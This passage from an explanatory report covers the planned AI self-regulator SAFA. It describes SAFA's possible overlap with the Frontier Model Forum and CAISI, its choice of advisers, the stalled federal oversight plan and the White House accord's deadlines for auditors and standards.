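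No published plan divides the work between SAFA and the Forum. The Forum could keep its research and its private sharing of threat information, while SAFA turned agreed definitions into standards that auditors can check. Incident reporting would be harder to divide, because the Forum has already written about it. SAFA may also overlap with CAISI. Some in the working group think that CAISI lacks the resources to test ever more complex models and want SAFA to add tests of its own, but they haven't settled this, according to 李.

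SAFA would need benchmarks to decide which models require evaluation, and whoever writes them would decide which companies it covers. The planners don't expect the first round to include Meta or most developers of open models, though they could be included later if their models get stronger. A company that is left out avoids the cost of evaluation for now, but it may have no say in a threshold that applies to its next model. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, half of the Forum's members, aren't among SAFA's founders.

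The scientific advisers under discussion include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, although some people on the list of possible leaders and advisers hadn't yet been approached. Christiano and METR, then under an earlier name, both helped shape the 2023 lists. 李 notes that Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he isn't independent of all three founders. If Barnes and Christiano took part, SAFA would be drawing on the same small group of researchers as everyone else, so its agreement with the Forum's list would provide little independent confirmation.

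### Why the founders gave up on federal oversight

Thomas (2026), writing on Lawfare, proposed a federally supervised self-regulator in April. Google, one of the Forum's founders, adopted the FINRA structure in a policy paper that June, and Hassabis called for a similar body in July, also with federal supervision. Supporters soon included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which was sceptical of the enthusiasm. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that by 20 July the administration was considering such a watchdog, though it was unclear what tests it would require or who would pay.

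Then the federal plan stalled. Stan says this happened because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The two explanations are compatible, since opposition from two of the country's most powerful executives would make officials hesitate. But both accounts rely on The Information's reporting, so they don't confirm each other.

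李 reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. If that is right, any later federal rules would start from a text the companies had written. The history of the Forum's own list shows no equally clear case of officials leaving the drafting to companies.

The founders may regard SAFA as a stopgap. Amodei was still asking Congress for binding rules two months after the plan became public. A person who had been involved in the Forum's work was doubtful about SAFA and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

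SAFA had no confirmed launch by 4 December 2026, consistent with its founders' target of the end of the year or early 2027. The White House accord has moved faster. Its signatories, who include Meta, xAI and Nvidia as well as SAFA's three founders, have promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes a White House statement giving those dates in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Unless SAFA opens within weeks, the companies will choose their first auditors before it has accredited any.
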